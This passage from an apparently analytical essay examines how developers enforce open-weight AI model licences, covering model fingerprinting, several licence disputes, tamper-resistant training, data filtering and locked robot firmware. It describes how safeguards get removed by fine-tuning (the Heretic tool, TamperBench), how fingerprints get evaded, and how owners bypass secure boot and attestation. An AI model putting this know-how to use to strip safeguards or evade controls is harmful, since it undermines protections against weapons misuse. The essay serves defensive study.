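The argument that defeated D-Link works only if copyright covers the product. A defendant who shows that the GPL is invalid has no right to copy the code. But copyright may not cover model weights, and if it does not, a defendant who shows that a model licence is invalid is free to copy the model. Robot makers do not have this problem, but *MDY* may weaken their claim that a buyer who arms a robot infringes copyright by switching it on again. A court might answer that mounting a rifle copies nothing, and that a maker such as Boston Dynamics is ending the buyer's licence to achieve what Blizzard could not achieve through a condition.

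Commercial terms have more in common with copyleft. A company that ignores Moonshot AI's revenue threshold owes the price of a licence, as Hancom did, and can remedy the breach by paying it. Requirements to display a name or include a licence are also easy to meet, and outsiders can check compliance by examining the product, as programmers did when they found BusyBox in televisions. Developers of open-weight models can reasonably expect many companies to comply with such terms after receiving a letter, even though the legal basis is weaker than for code.

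Bans on harmful uses lack these advantages. Breaches usually happen out of sight, and violators can comply only by giving up the activity. A router maker that received a letter from Welte could comply and keep selling routers, but a surveillance software company would have to abandon its product or rebuild it on another model. It therefore has much more reason to fight or to hide what it is doing.

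The harm from breaking a safety term usually falls on someone other than the developer, which makes such terms weaker, and the Vizio case might help with this. If buyers can enforce the GPL as third-party beneficiaries, a developer could write a licence that expressly gives the same right to people harmed by a forbidden use. A woman whose neighbour used a model to make sexual images of her could then sue under the licence, and would have a real loss to prove. She would still need to show that the neighbour had accepted the terms. In many places she could already sue him under privacy law, which doesn't require this.

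## Detecting violations of model licences, and what followed

Programmers found BusyBox in televisions by examining the software on the device. Finding an AI model inside a product is often harder, because many companies run the model on their own servers and outsiders see only its answers. Outsiders have still identified models several times by looking for a model fingerprint, a trait that makes a model recognisable inside another company's product. Some fingerprints occur naturally, and developers plant others before release.

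### Names, settings and tokenizers

Careless copying is the easiest to detect. A company that builds on someone else's model may leave the model's name in its software, where a customer can read it by intercepting traffic between the program and the company's servers. If the company publishes its weights, they normally come with a configuration file that describes the network's design and often names the model family. Names are easy to delete, so a missing name doesn't show that the company built the model itself.

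A tokenizer is harder to change. It splits text into numbered pieces, called tokens, before the model reads it. Most model families have their own list of tokens, and a model cannot switch lists without much retraining. Many online services charge by the token and report how many tokens each request used, so an outsider can submit odd strings of text and check whether the counts always match those from the suspected model's tokenizer. A match is strong evidence but not proof, because a company can train its own model from scratch with a published tokenizer.

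### Comparing weights and answers

If both models' weights are available, the developer can compare them directly, as Douyin did in Beijing. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly. A copier can disguise copied weights by reordering the network's units, so some methods look for similarities that reordering doesn't hide. *The Shape of Ownership* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) mentions two such methods. HuRef looks for directions in the weights that stay stable, and REEF compares the models' internal activity.

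Many products give outsiders only answers. For these, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, designed a test that needs no preparation before the model's release. It works as follows:

1. The tester writes many short, random openings that could continue in many ways. "To be or not to" would be useless, because almost any model continues it with "be".
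2. The tester gives each opening to the suspect product and to the developer's model, and counts how often both produce the same next token.
3. The tester repeats the comparison with control models, which do similar work but are not the suspect's source.
4. The test reports a match only if the suspect agrees with the developer's model significantly more often than with every one of the controls. The threshold allows a 5% risk that chance alone produced the result.

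Suppose a suspect model agrees with the developer's model on 620 of 1,000 openings and with the closest control on 410. Chance would almost never produce such a gap. If the figures were 440 and 410, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 9% of the time, and the result would not count as a match.

Nikolić and colleagues tried the test on more than 600 models from Hugging Face. With 3,000 openings, it found 80–90% of the derived models, and 90–95% of the matches it reported were correct. On the larger of their two benchmarks, going from 1,000 openings to 2,000 raised the share of derived models found from 68% to 77%, but lowered the share of matches that were correct from 94% to 92%. The extra openings also picked up weaker similarities between unrelated models.

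Accuracy depends heavily on the controls. When the researchers used four randomly chosen controls on that benchmark instead of all 57, fewer than 10% of the reported matches were correct. Two medical models may agree because both learned medicine, so a tester who uses only general chatbots as controls will wrongly conclude that they are related.

A match is also weaker evidence if the developer found it by screening many products. Suppose a test detects 85% of the products that contain a developer's model and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. If the developer screens 1,000 products and 10 contain its model, the test will detect eight or nine of them and wrongly flag about 20 others. Most licence disputes start with a particular suspicion, which makes a match stronger evidence. When the tester named the suspected source in advance, nearly all the matches that Nikolić and colleagues found were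 correct.

Their largest models had 4 billion parameters (weights), far fewer than leading models. They also assumed that the suspected company was not trying to evade the test. A company could evade it by adding noise to its answers or by retraining the model so heavily that little of the resemblance remains.

Another approach uses the order of the training data. A model tends to memorise text from late in training slightly better than text from early on, so a developer that recorded the order can check whether a suspect model shows the same pattern. In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025), unrelated models all gave p-values above 0.1, meaning that chance alone would produce results at least as strong more than 10% of the time, so the usual 5% threshold would not have wrongly flagged any of them.

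### Planting secret answers

A developer can make its model easier to recognise by teaching it unusual answers to secret questions. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (Nasery, Hayase and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that begins by having a language model write ordinary-looking questions. For each question, the developer ranks its model's possible next tokens by probability, sets aside the top ones that together account for 80% of the probability, and picks one of the next three at random. For example, if the model would normally recommend apples or cherries for a pie, the planted answer might be quince, which is sensible but uncommon.

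The developer then fine-tunes the model to give these answers. To preserve the model's other abilities, the developer mixes in text from the original model and repeatedly moves the weights back towards their original values. Later, it asks a suspect product the secret questions and counts how many answers match.

The strength of the evidence depends on how often an unrelated model would give a planted answer by chance. If that happens 1% of the time and the questions are independent, the chance of exactly five matches in ten questions is

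252 × 0.01⁵ × 0.99⁵ ≈ 0.000000024

where 252 is the number of ways to choose five questions from ten. Six or more matches are so unlikely that they barely change the total, so five or more happen by chance about 2.4 times in 100 million. The result is very sensitive to the 1% assumption.

| Chance that an unrelated model gives each planted answer | Chance of five or more matches in ten |
|---|---|
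| 1% | 2.4 in 100 million |
| 1.4% | 13 in 100 million |
| 10% | 1.6 in 1,000 |
| One in three | 21 in 100 |

Nasery and colleagues found that the model gave the planted answers an average probability of 1.4% before fine-tuning. But they can guarantee only that the result in the table's last row holds for every unrelated model. The developer chose secretly among three candidates, so a model that happened to favour those three tokens would match a third of the time.

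Asking more questions solves this problem. By their formula, a developer that asks 1,024 questions and requires more than 426 matches will wrongly claim an unrelated model less than once in a million times, even in the one-in-three case. The main reason to plant many secret answers is that each question may work only once, because a company that recognises it can block it afterwards. Nasery and colleagues planted 24,576 secret answers in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B without a significant loss of performance.

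After they fine-tuned the marked model on Alpaca, a standard set of instructions and replies, it still gave 77% of 1,024 planted answers. At that rate, a ten-question test that requires five matches would still identify the model about 99% of the time. Dropping the measures that protect the model's other abilities raised the share of answers that survived from 77% to 97%, but lowered the model's average benchmark score from 61.1 to 58.0.

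Sun and colleagues got much worse results with the same method on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B. The method failed after all four kinds of fine-tuning they tried, including training on Alpaca. It also usually failed when they put a standing instruction before each question, as most commercial products do. These results suggest that a developer should test survival on its own model before relying on the method. They do not refute the 77% figure, because Sun and colleagues were promoting a rival method and used a different model and training set-up.

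Their own method, PROSE, trains the model to structure its conclusions in certain patterns when it answers questions in one field, such as mathematics, rather than to give particular answers. The patterns concern how the parts of a sentence relate in meaning, so they can survive a change of wording. To test a suspect model, the developer asks it 100 ordinary mathematics questions and claims it as their own if more than 22 of the conclusions fit the patterns. PROSE passed all 57 checks on marked models, which included compressing the model and translating its answers into another language and back. It also still worked after all four kinds of fine-tuning tested.

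The threshold of 22 should keep false claims below one in 1,000 if an unrelated model's conclusions fit the patterns no more than 2.95% of the time. That condition may not hold. The 2.95% figure is the upper limit that a standard 95% calculation gives after no matches in 100 answers, and although Sun and colleagues report no false claims, they tested only three unmarked models. A rival model whose training data happened to favour the same patterns could exceed that limit.

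*From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) also avoids relying on a few exact answers, by spreading a hidden signature over many natural-looking replies. The developer can reconstruct the signature even if some replies fail, and it survived every change in the paper's tests on three models. None of these methods helps a developer that has already published an unmarked model. For that case, *RAFP* (Tsai, Liang and colleagues, 2025) searches for rare prompts that already draw distinctive replies from an existing model, and reports that these replies largely persist after fine-tuning. Some of the researchers work at Meta, which has released many unmarked models.

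A developer that supplies weights to a few known customers can also plant a different set of answers in each copy, and so identify the customer whose copy leaked. To avoid detection, customers could pool their copies and refuse any question on which the copies disagree. Nasery and colleagues respond by planting each answer in a random selection of copies, so that any group of customers will share some. In simulations with 2,048 copies and three colluding customers, they almost always identified one of the three if they used more than 2,048 planted answers.

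### From the model to the breach

All these methods identify a model, not what people do with it. Suppose a police contractor's chatbot gives all of Meta's secret answers. Meta would know that the contractor uses Llama, which the licence generally allows, but not whether the contractor uses it for forbidden surveillance. Evidence of forbidden surveillance would have to come from elsewhere, such as a sales brochure, a procurement record or an employee.

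Commercial terms are easier to check once the developer has identified the model. A company's accounts, for example, may show whether its revenue is above Moonshot AI's threshold.

The methods also require access to a model's weights, its traffic or people who can be questioned. Outsiders have none of these when a company runs a model on an offline server for its own staff, so d in the deterrence formula is close to zero unless an insider talks. A court can order the company to disclose what it runs, but the developer first needs enough evidence to bring a plausible claim.

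A match may not prove that anyone copied the weights. Sun and colleagues trained a new model on 1,000 answers from a marked model, only 50 of them about mathematics. The new model showed the planted patterns in 57 of 100 test answers, well above the threshold of 22. Such a match can help a developer whose terms forbid training on its model's outputs. But a developer that accuses a company of copying its weights has to rule out that the company only trained on its model's answers, perhaps after finding them online.

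### Five disputes

**LLaMA, 2023.** Meta offered its first LLaMA models to approved researchers on February 24, 2023, under a non-commercial licence. About a week later, someone posted a link to the whole package on the message board 4chan, and users put copies on GitHub and Hugging Face, according to *Runaway LLaMA*. The copies could be identified without a fingerprint because they carried the model's name. On March 20, an agent for Meta (2023) sent GitHub a copyright notice about llama-dl, a project that helped people download the weights. The agent said that most copies of the project infringed too, so GitHub applied the notice to all 403 repositories in the network. However, Meta could not send a notice to everyone sharing the files through BitTorrent.

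**Pangu and Qwen, 2025.** In July 2025, an anonymous group calling itself HonestAGI claimed that Huawei had built its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 14B. The group compared how much the weights varied from layer to layer and reported a correlation of 0.927 between the two models. Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied that it had trained Pangu on top of another company's model, and said it had followed the licences of the open-source code it used. A high correlation is evidence of copying only if independently trained models score much lower, and the two sides never agreed on a test that would settle this. Alibaba had released that Qwen model under Apache 2.0, so Huawei would have been free to build on it if it kept the required notices, and the accusation mainly threatened Huawei's reputation for developing its own models.

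**Cursor and Kimi, March 2026.** The company behind the coding tool Cursor launched Composer 2 without mentioning that it had built the model on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. VentureBeat reports that a developer called Fynn intercepted Cursor's traffic within hours and found a model name containing "kimi-k2p5-rl". Cursor's previous model had blocked this kind of interception, and the company soon blocked it again, but Fynn's post drew 2.6 million views. A statistical test might have missed the Kimi base. Cursor's Lee Robinson said that only about a quarter of the computing power behind Composer 2 had gone into that base, and Nikolić and colleagues warn about such heavy retraining.

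Kimi K2.5's licence, like K2's, requires large commercial products to display the model's name. In a post quoted by Dataconomy, Robinson wrote that Cursor was following the licence. Moonshot AI then congratulated Cursor and said, in a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), that Cursor used the model through the hosting company Fireworks AI "as part of an authorized commercial partnership". Neither company said in its statement whether the partnership replaced the display requirement. VentureBeat thought that Cursor might not have met the requirement at first. A co-founder of Cursor called the omission a mistake, and the dispute ended there. Outsiders had correctly identified the model but could not have known about the private agreement, so correctly identifying a model may not establish a breach.

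**Rakuten and DeepSeek, March 2026.** On March 17, Rakuten released Rakuten AI 3.0, developed with Japanese government support, under Apache 2.0 and called it Japan's largest high-performance AI model (Rakuten, 2026). Within days, according to Coinlive, users found the label "deepseek_v3" in its configuration file and noticed that its size and design matched DeepSeek's model. Rakuten had credited the open-source community without naming the model it started from. The label shows that Rakuten used DeepSeek's design but doesn't prove that it used DeepSeek's weights, since a company could in principle train new weights on that design. Because both companies had published their weights, anyone with enough storage could compare them.

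Recording Law's *AI Model Licensing* says Rakuten had also deleted DeepSeek's original MIT licence file. If so, Rakuten breached that licence, though it could repair the breach by restoring the file.

**Heretic, May 2026.** Heretic is a tool that removes safeguards from open-weight models. Techyon's *Heretic has been served a legal notice by Meta, Inc* reports that a company acting for Meta sent the project a legal notice, and that the project removed all Llama derivatives from the model repositories it controlled. AI Productivity's *Meta Sends Legal Notice to Heretic, an Open-Source LLM Project* notes that Meta's claims were not fully public. Meta could point to its acceptable-use policy, which forbids users to remove safety measures intentionally.

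Meta's notice led to the removal of Llama models that an identifiable person controlled, but the tool stayed available. The Heretic Project declared itself "under attack" and, to make future notices less effective, began to reduce its dependence on American companies. It copied its source code to a German site and released the program through a peer-to-peer network. Its maintainer acknowledged that nearly all the altered models were still on Hugging Face, although a few users had uploaded some to a Chinese site.

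### Letters instead of lawsuits

None of these five disputes is known to have led to a lawsuit by the developer. This fits Henderson and Lemley's finding that no model developer had gone to court over its terms by the end of 2024. Five well-publicised disputes are not enough to conclude that no developer has sued since, because a quiet settlement or a case against a small company could easily go unnoticed.

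A partial exception concerns a hosted service. In December 2024 Microsoft sued a group that had used stolen customer credentials to access its Azure OpenAI service and make harmful images. Microsoft asked for damages and an injunction, and the court let it seize a website the group used. It sued mainly under computer-crime and related laws, which applied because the group had broken into Microsoft's own servers.

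Legal letters suit developers of open-weight models because they cost little and avoid a ruling on who owns the weights. Publicity can have a similar effect, as it did for Kimi without any known legal threat.

### What hosts and cloud companies can do

Many takedown letters go to the website that stores a model rather than the person who uploaded it. US copyright law protects a website from liability for its users' uploads if, among other things, it promptly removes material after a valid notice. Websites therefore tend to remove material first and deal with disputes afterwards. In Hugging Face's *Legal issue(s)*, staff told an uploader that Hugging Face had to cut off access after a notice from the company Slingshot AI, and invited the uploader to send a counter-notice. AI developers also use this procedure, and Hugging Face's public archive, *takedown-notices*, includes a May 2024 notice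 from Stability AI.

If the uploader files a counter-notice, the website can restore the files after 10 to 14 business days unless the developer sues the uploader. A developer that sues risks a ruling that nobody owns the weights. Hosts can also remove a model under their own terms of service, which doesn't require a copyright, but they can remove only the copies on their own sites.

Cloud companies can do more, because they can control who runs a model as well as who downloads it. Fireworks AI knew which model its customer Cursor was using and could have cut Cursor off. If a developer signs agreements with a few such providers, it regains some of the control it would have as a host, at least over customers who would rather pay a provider than run the model themselves. These agreements are probably the best way to enforce a commercial threshold like Moonshot AI's, since the providers are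 large companies that need the developer's goodwill.

It works less well for bans on harmful uses. A provider earns money from the customer and usually has no duty to enforce another company's licence. Customers can also rent bare machines and load the weights themselves. The provider may then see how much computing power they use, but not which model they run or what they ask it. Smaller models don't need a cloud. In November 2026, Willison was running a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters on a laptop.

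Governments can put more pressure on cloud companies than developers can. Khawam argues that export controls can still work after a developer has published its weights, but only if they target the right chokepoints. Computing power is one candidate. In November 2026, the US Commerce Department issued a rule restricting China's remote access to advanced computing (Kurland, 2026, *New Export Controls on Remote Access*). The Trump administration was also reportedly considering an order that would make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models (Lawfare). Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter against broad restrictions on open models.

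Such an order could stop American clouds from offering Kimi even to customers who follow Moonshot AI's licence, so it would enforce the government's policy rather than the developer's. It also wouldn't apply outside the United States, so a Chinese cloud company could keep serving the same weights to anyone willing to use it.

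## Safeguards trained into the weights

Takedown letters and agreements with cloud companies work only against people the developer can find. Developers can also try to train a restriction into the model, so that every copy has it. Most already do this in a basic way by training their models to refuse harmful requests.

Refusals are a weak restriction once someone else holds the weights. Ordinary safety training mostly teaches a model when to withhold knowledge, and the knowledge stays in the weights. People routinely remove such safeguards at low cost, and Casper and colleagues report that thousands of open-weight text models now exist in versions fine-tuned to disable them. Heretic, the tool that drew a legal notice from Meta, is also designed to remove safeguards. Other users weaken them by accident. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues found in *TamperBench* (2026) that even fine-tuning on harmless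 data can make a model more likely to answer harmful requests.

Timing also favours the attacker. A developer must choose its defence before release and cannot improve it in copies already downloaded. Attackers can study the defence for years, try as often as they like, and need to succeed only once. If each attempt independently had a 1% chance of success, at least one of 300 attempts would succeed about 95% of the time (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). Unless an open-weight developer encrypts the weights so that holders cannot alter them, it can only try to make altering them expensive.

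### Training against a simulated attacker

Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Destructing Models*, proposed training a model so that it gives an attacker no head start on a harmful task. Despite the name, nothing in the model breaks. The aim is to make fine-tuning it for that task as hard as starting from random weights. They measure the head start as

H = max M(f(θ, D)) − max M(f(θ₀, D))

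where θ stands for the published weights, θ₀ for random weights, D for the attacker's examples, f for a way of fine-tuning, and M for the resulting score on the harmful task. Each maximum is the best score among the methods that the attacker can afford to try. If H is zero or less, the published model is useless to the attacker.

The researchers tried this on BERT-tiny, a very small language model, using short professional biographies. They wanted the model to identify a person's profession but not their gender. They first replaced all the pronouns with "they", because otherwise even a randomly initialized model could learn to identify gender from ten examples. During training, they repeatedly simulated an attacker who fine-tuned the model to identify gender, and adjusted the weights so that the attempt would fail. The finished model gave later attackers almost no advantage over starting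 with a random model, even when they tried 50 combinations of settings, and it still identified professions well. An older method that removed information about gender without simulating any fine-tuning had no effect.

In 2024, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, applied a similar idea to Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model with 8 billion weights. Their method, TAR, starts from a model that already has an ordinary safeguard and then repeats a cycle:

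1. Fine-tune a copy of the model on dangerous material for 64 steps. A step is one adjustment of the weights after the model processes a batch of examples.
2. Measure how much of the forbidden ability the altered copy has regained.
3. Adjust the original weights so that the same attack would regain less, while keeping the model's ordinary abilities.

In symbols, the developer looks for the weights θ that minimise

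a × E[T(attack(θ))] + b × K(θ)

T is small when the model still lacks the forbidden ability after an attack, and E averages T over the simulated attacks. K is small when the model keeps its ordinary abilities. The developer sets a and b according to how much each goal matters.

The choice of T mattered. When Tamirisa and colleagues rewarded the model for making large errors on dangerous text, it resisted the first few steps of an attack but then quickly regained the dangerous capability. They got better results by rewarding uncertainty, so that the attacked model spread its predictions almost evenly over all possible next words.

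They tested the result with multiple-choice questions on subjects closely related to weapons work. They averaged the biosecurity scores over 26 attacks, most of them 500 steps long. Random guessing would score 25%.

| Version of the model | Biosecurity score before attack | Biosecurity score after attack | Score on other subjects before attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 70.5% | 70.5% | 67.3% |
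| LLMU, the most durable older method tested | 29.9% | 61.3% | 65.5% |
| TAR | 28.1% | 35.2% | 54.7% |

TAR blocked access to most of the knowledge, but the model's score on other subjects fell by 12.6 percentage points. The average loss across biosecurity, chemical security and cybersecurity was 10.6 points. With a smaller value of the parameter *a*, the biosecurity model scored 62.5% on other subjects, but its biosecurity score after an attack rose to 39.9%. TAR was less successful at protecting refusals. After fine-tuning attacks, harmful prompts succeeded 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model.

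### Retesting the early claims

These results depended on details that an attacker can change. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) found that TAR's resistance to a 1,000-step attack varied with the order of the attacker's examples, and warned against relying too heavily on such defences. Tamirisa and colleagues confirmed the finding and traced it to a software fault that had made their test attacks reuse example orders from training. They also found that dangerous material had leaked into the data meant to preserve ordinary abilities. After they corrected both problems, TAR still withstood most 500-step attacks, but its resistance at 1,000 steps remained unreliable.

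TAR also resisted attacks included in its training much better than attacks that weren't. One kind of attack raised the biosecurity score to 58.7% when Tamirisa and colleagues left it out of the training, but the score was 29.7% when they included it. They concluded that developers can patch particular weaknesses. That is true before release, but a weakness discovered later will remain in every copy already released.

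Another defence from the same period tries to make a model's internal representation of harmful material look like random noise. *Representation Noising* (2024) acknowledges that the defence's success was very sensitive to the settings. Changing only the seed, the arbitrary number that starts the computer's random choices, could determine whether the model withstood an attack.

According to Casper and colleagues, developers of these defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of hostile examples, but other researchers find much less. As of August 2026, the best independent test result that Casper and colleagues knew of was resistance to only several hundred steps.

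In the broadest comparison, Hossain and colleagues tested 21 open-weight models, including five with added defences, against nine kinds of tampering. They searched for the most effective settings for each attack on each model. They scored the models' answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, giving higher scores to more willing, specific and convincing answers. They counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a general knowledge test. Every model's answers scored above 0.74 under at least one attack.

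TAR lowered the highest harmfulness score by 0.12 compared with the undefended model. However, the TAR model scored about 18% on the general test before any attack, while the undefended model scored about 45%. Eight percentage points of the difference came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest came mostly from wrong answers. Few developers would publish such a model, because most users would choose a better one.

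Hossain and colleagues also tried a much weaker attack, with at most 64 steps and only 2% harmful examples. After they tuned a defence called Booster against it, the harmfulness score on one Qwen model fell from 0.56 to 0.07. The improvement was smaller on other models, and no tuned defence gave much protection against the full attack. Defences like Booster may therefore help against careless users whose data might contain a few harmful examples, but a determined attacker would not keep to these limits.

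Most of the models in these tests had 8 billion weights or fewer. In limited trials, models with 32 billion and 70 billion were about as easy to alter. The tests covered models trained to refuse dangerous requests, not models that had never learned the dangerous material. Better training may also produce stronger safeguards, and *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) explores simulating attacks on a larger scale. But even a model that resisted all harmful fine-tuning could still be tampered with in other ways, as *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues.

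### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Developers can instead remove dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training several models with 6.9 billion weights each from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. They wanted the models to lack specialised knowledge of biology that could help someone make a weapon.

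Their filter had two stages. A simple program first searched each document for terms from a list and passed those that contained fewer than two, about 92% of the total. A small language model then classified the rest as documents to keep or remove. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. For their strictest version, the researchers skipped the second stage and removed every document the first had flagged, including many harmless ones.

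The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on general tests. The researchers then tried to train the missing biology into them with up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens. The filtered models still had much less of this knowledge than the unfiltered model, and they withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the older defences in the study. Fine-tuning on unrelated text did not give them this knowledge, but it quickly undid the older defences.

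This is the most promising result for safeguards in open weights, but 10,000 steps is not a large obstacle in itself. The Effective Altruism Forum post *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* estimates that this many steps cost about $200 in computing, and notes that nobody has rigorously studied how the cost changes with model size. O'Brien and colleagues agree that someone who can run 100 steps can usually run thousands more.

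O'Brien and colleagues expect an attacker's main expense to be the training material. The test questions and documents they used had cost other researchers more than $200,000 to produce, and those were fairly harmless substitutes for real weapons knowledge. They think an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars and find expert help. If so, filtering would stop many individuals but few states. The estimate is uncertain because nobody knows how good the material has to be. As with refusals, one group could undo the protection for everyone.

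Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using facts that the user supplies. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions and gave filtered models a summary of the scientific paper that contained each answer. The models did well. Adding a defence that disrupts the model's processing of dangerous subjects reduced this problem, but fine-tuning undid the defence. O'Brien and colleagues point out that people who can find the right paper can also read it, so the model may add little. The model could still help a novice who cannot understand the paper alone.

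How much text a filter removes also matters. For its open-weight gpt-oss models, OpenAI roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) compared the larger gpt-oss model with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability trained on the full amount, and found no clear difference in biology. This does not contradict O'Brien and colleagues, who tried to remove the dangerous subject entirely, because a model trained on half as much text about a subject may still learn most of it.

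### Which restrictions training can enforce

Filtering training data works best for a well-defined body of knowledge. Casper and colleagues conclude that removing a whole scientific or engineering field can produce a durable safeguard, while removing toxic text or a very narrow scientific topic does not. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that science differs from toxicity because specialised facts come from a small share of documents and a model cannot easily work them out otherwise, whereas rudeness or a willingness to obey harmful requests requires no particular facts. They also tested models that another team had trained on text without toxic material, and found that these did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered models.

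Most use restrictions concern purposes, and a forbidden purpose may need only ordinary skills, such as the persuasive writing in a fraudulent email. A vision model that finds tractors in aerial photographs has most of the skills needed to find tanks, and an army can supply the pictures of tanks to train it further. The developer would have to remove the useful skill to prevent the harmful use. Hacking is a difficult middle case because network defenders need to know much of what attackers know.

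Self-destructing models block a task instead of removing facts. Henderson and colleagues give military drones and the identification of dissidents as examples of harmful uses. The developer must define the harmful task in advance and collect examples of it. The task must also be separable from the tasks the developer wants to keep. Identifying gender was separable from identifying profession in the biographies, at least for a very small model, but recognising tanks may not be separable from recognising tractors.

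Training helps even less with commercial terms, which depend on facts about the company running the model, such as its revenue. So the safeguards that have worked best so far cover only a small part of a typical acceptable-use policy, such as the ban on biological weapons, though that part covers some of the worst possible harms.

A filter also protects only the model that the developer applies it to. If another open-weight model of similar ability has the missing knowledge, an attacker can use that one. Henderson and colleagues similarly argue that restricting access to models works only if every developer of a comparable model does it.

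### Testing the worst case before release

No safeguard in the weights is fully reliable, so a developer can assume that someone will remove the safeguards and ask whether the altered model would be too dangerous to release. OpenAI did this before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues considered a skilled attacker who could spend more than a million dollars on computing but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They used OpenAI's training methods to make gpt-oss as capable as they could in biology and hacking.

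The researchers removed nearly all of the model's refusals without reducing its general abilities. On one set of questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the altered model scored higher than the experts. A developer that tested only the released version would have seriously underestimated what the model could do.

The altered model was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. It scored one point higher than OpenAI's hosted model o3 on one of four internal biology tests and lower on the other three. It was also worse than o3 at hacking and could not complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" risk level, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*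 (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reached the same conclusion about the altered gpt-oss.

The tests are good evidence of what a capable attacker could have done in 2025, but they cannot establish an upper limit. Wallace and colleagues used fairly small datasets and simple tools, and did not restore the biology text that OpenAI had left out. Future attackers may also have better methods and other models to combine with gpt-oss, whose weights will still be available. The result is also weak evidence about newer models. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open-weight models could eventually reach the High level.

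OpenAI also considered how much gpt-oss would add to the risk from models that people could already download. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model had already matched or nearly matched gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues had not fine-tuned those other models for harm, so the comparison probably exaggerated the advantage of gpt-oss. Considering existing models is reasonable, since withholding one model achieves little if an equally dangerous one is available. But if every developer reasons this way, small increases can add up to a large one. Ten releases that each improve a dangerous ability by 3% improve it by about 34% overall (1.03¹⁰). Wallace and colleagues recognised this and recommended that developers also consider the absolute level of risk.

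Few developers publish tests of this kind. Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported hostile fine-tuning tests before release. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found no public evidence that the main open-weight developers rigorously tested their models with the safeguards removed. Developers may test more in private, but outsiders cannot judge a decision to release the weights without seeing the results. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* found that the safety sections of model documentation often gave only general warnings, without explaining which attacks make the safeguards fail.

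A developer that is unsure about the test results can first offer the model as a hosted service, watch how people misuse it, and publish the weights later. If the tests show a serious danger, it can keep the model hosted or train a new version without the dangerous material. Keeping the weights private restricts armies and criminals as well as companies, unless someone steals them, but it loses much of its value once another developer publishes a model that can do the same things.

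## Locked firmware, encrypted weights and the record of DRM

A developer that does not want to publish its weights can encrypt them for customers who need to run the model on their own machines, so that only a device with the right key can use them. Robot makers can lock firmware with similar techniques. Film studios and games companies have used such locks, known as digital rights management (DRM), since the 1990s, so there is a long record of how well they resist attempts by a device's owner to break them.

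### A locked robot from power-on to action

Suppose a company sells a four-legged robot and wants to keep buyers from arming it. The firmware supplies power only to attachments that the company has approved. The robot also carries a vision model whose weights the company wants to keep secret. With all the usual protections, the robot would start like this:

1. The main chip runs a short program called the boot ROM, which the factory built permanently into the silicon. The chip also holds the company's public key, which can check signatures but not make them, and a secret key unique to that chip.
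2. The boot ROM checks the company's signature on the next piece of firmware and runs it only if the signature is valid. That piece checks the one after it, and so on up to the program that moves the legs. This process is secure boot, and course slides from UT Austin call the sequence a chain of trust.
3. The chip signs a report of the software it has started and sends it to the company's server. This is remote attestation.
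4. If the report lists approved software, the server sends the key to the weights. The chip decrypts them inside protected hardware, an area that the robot's other software cannot read.
5. The robot starts work, and the firmware checks each attachment before powering it.

An owner with time and tools can attack every step. Reading the public key out of the chip doesn't help, because the company signs firmware with a matching private key that never leaves its offices. The chip's own secret key is more valuable, since anyone who has it can impersonate the chip. Extracting it may take laboratory equipment, although design mistakes sometimes make this much cheaper.

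Owners cannot forge the company's signature, so they try to get around the check. Disturbing the power supply at the right moment can make a chip skip an instruction, including one that rejects unsigned firmware. Owners can also look for a bug in firmware that the company did sign, or reinstall an old signed version with a known bug. Slides from the University of Arizona describe such downgrades as a way to break into Microsoft's Xbox 360. The company can update most firmware to fix bugs, but not the boot ROM.

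Attestation fails if the owner has extracted the chip's secret key and can sign a false report. It can also fail if the server accepts a genuine report from a different machine. Even an accurate report lists only the software that is running, so the developer cannot tell from it whether the robot is inspecting a pipeline or following a dissident.

The protected hardware has to decrypt the weights to use them, and an owner may be able to intercept the data as it moves between the processor and the memory. An owner who recovers the whole file can run it on any suitable computer, without the robot or its locks.

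An owner can sometimes get around a rule without breaking any locks, because firmware can act only on what it detects. A location rule, such as the no-fly maps that DJI built into its drones, depends on position signals that an owner may be able to falsify. In the invented case, an attachment with its own battery would never trigger the power rule, because the robot would carry the attachment without powering it.

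These locks can still make users keep the filters around a model, whereas anyone running ordinary open weights can remove them. With attestation, the developer can include a filter in the approved software and withhold the decryption key from any machine that isn't running that software. This works only if the machine can reach a server and nobody has broken the hardware's security. A robot that must start in a field with no signal has to store the key on board.

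### The owner as adversary

Encryption usually protects a message between two people from a third. With DRM, the person who receives the film or firmware may also be the adversary. A DVD player must contain a key that unlocks the disc to play a film, and its owner can open the player to look for the key.

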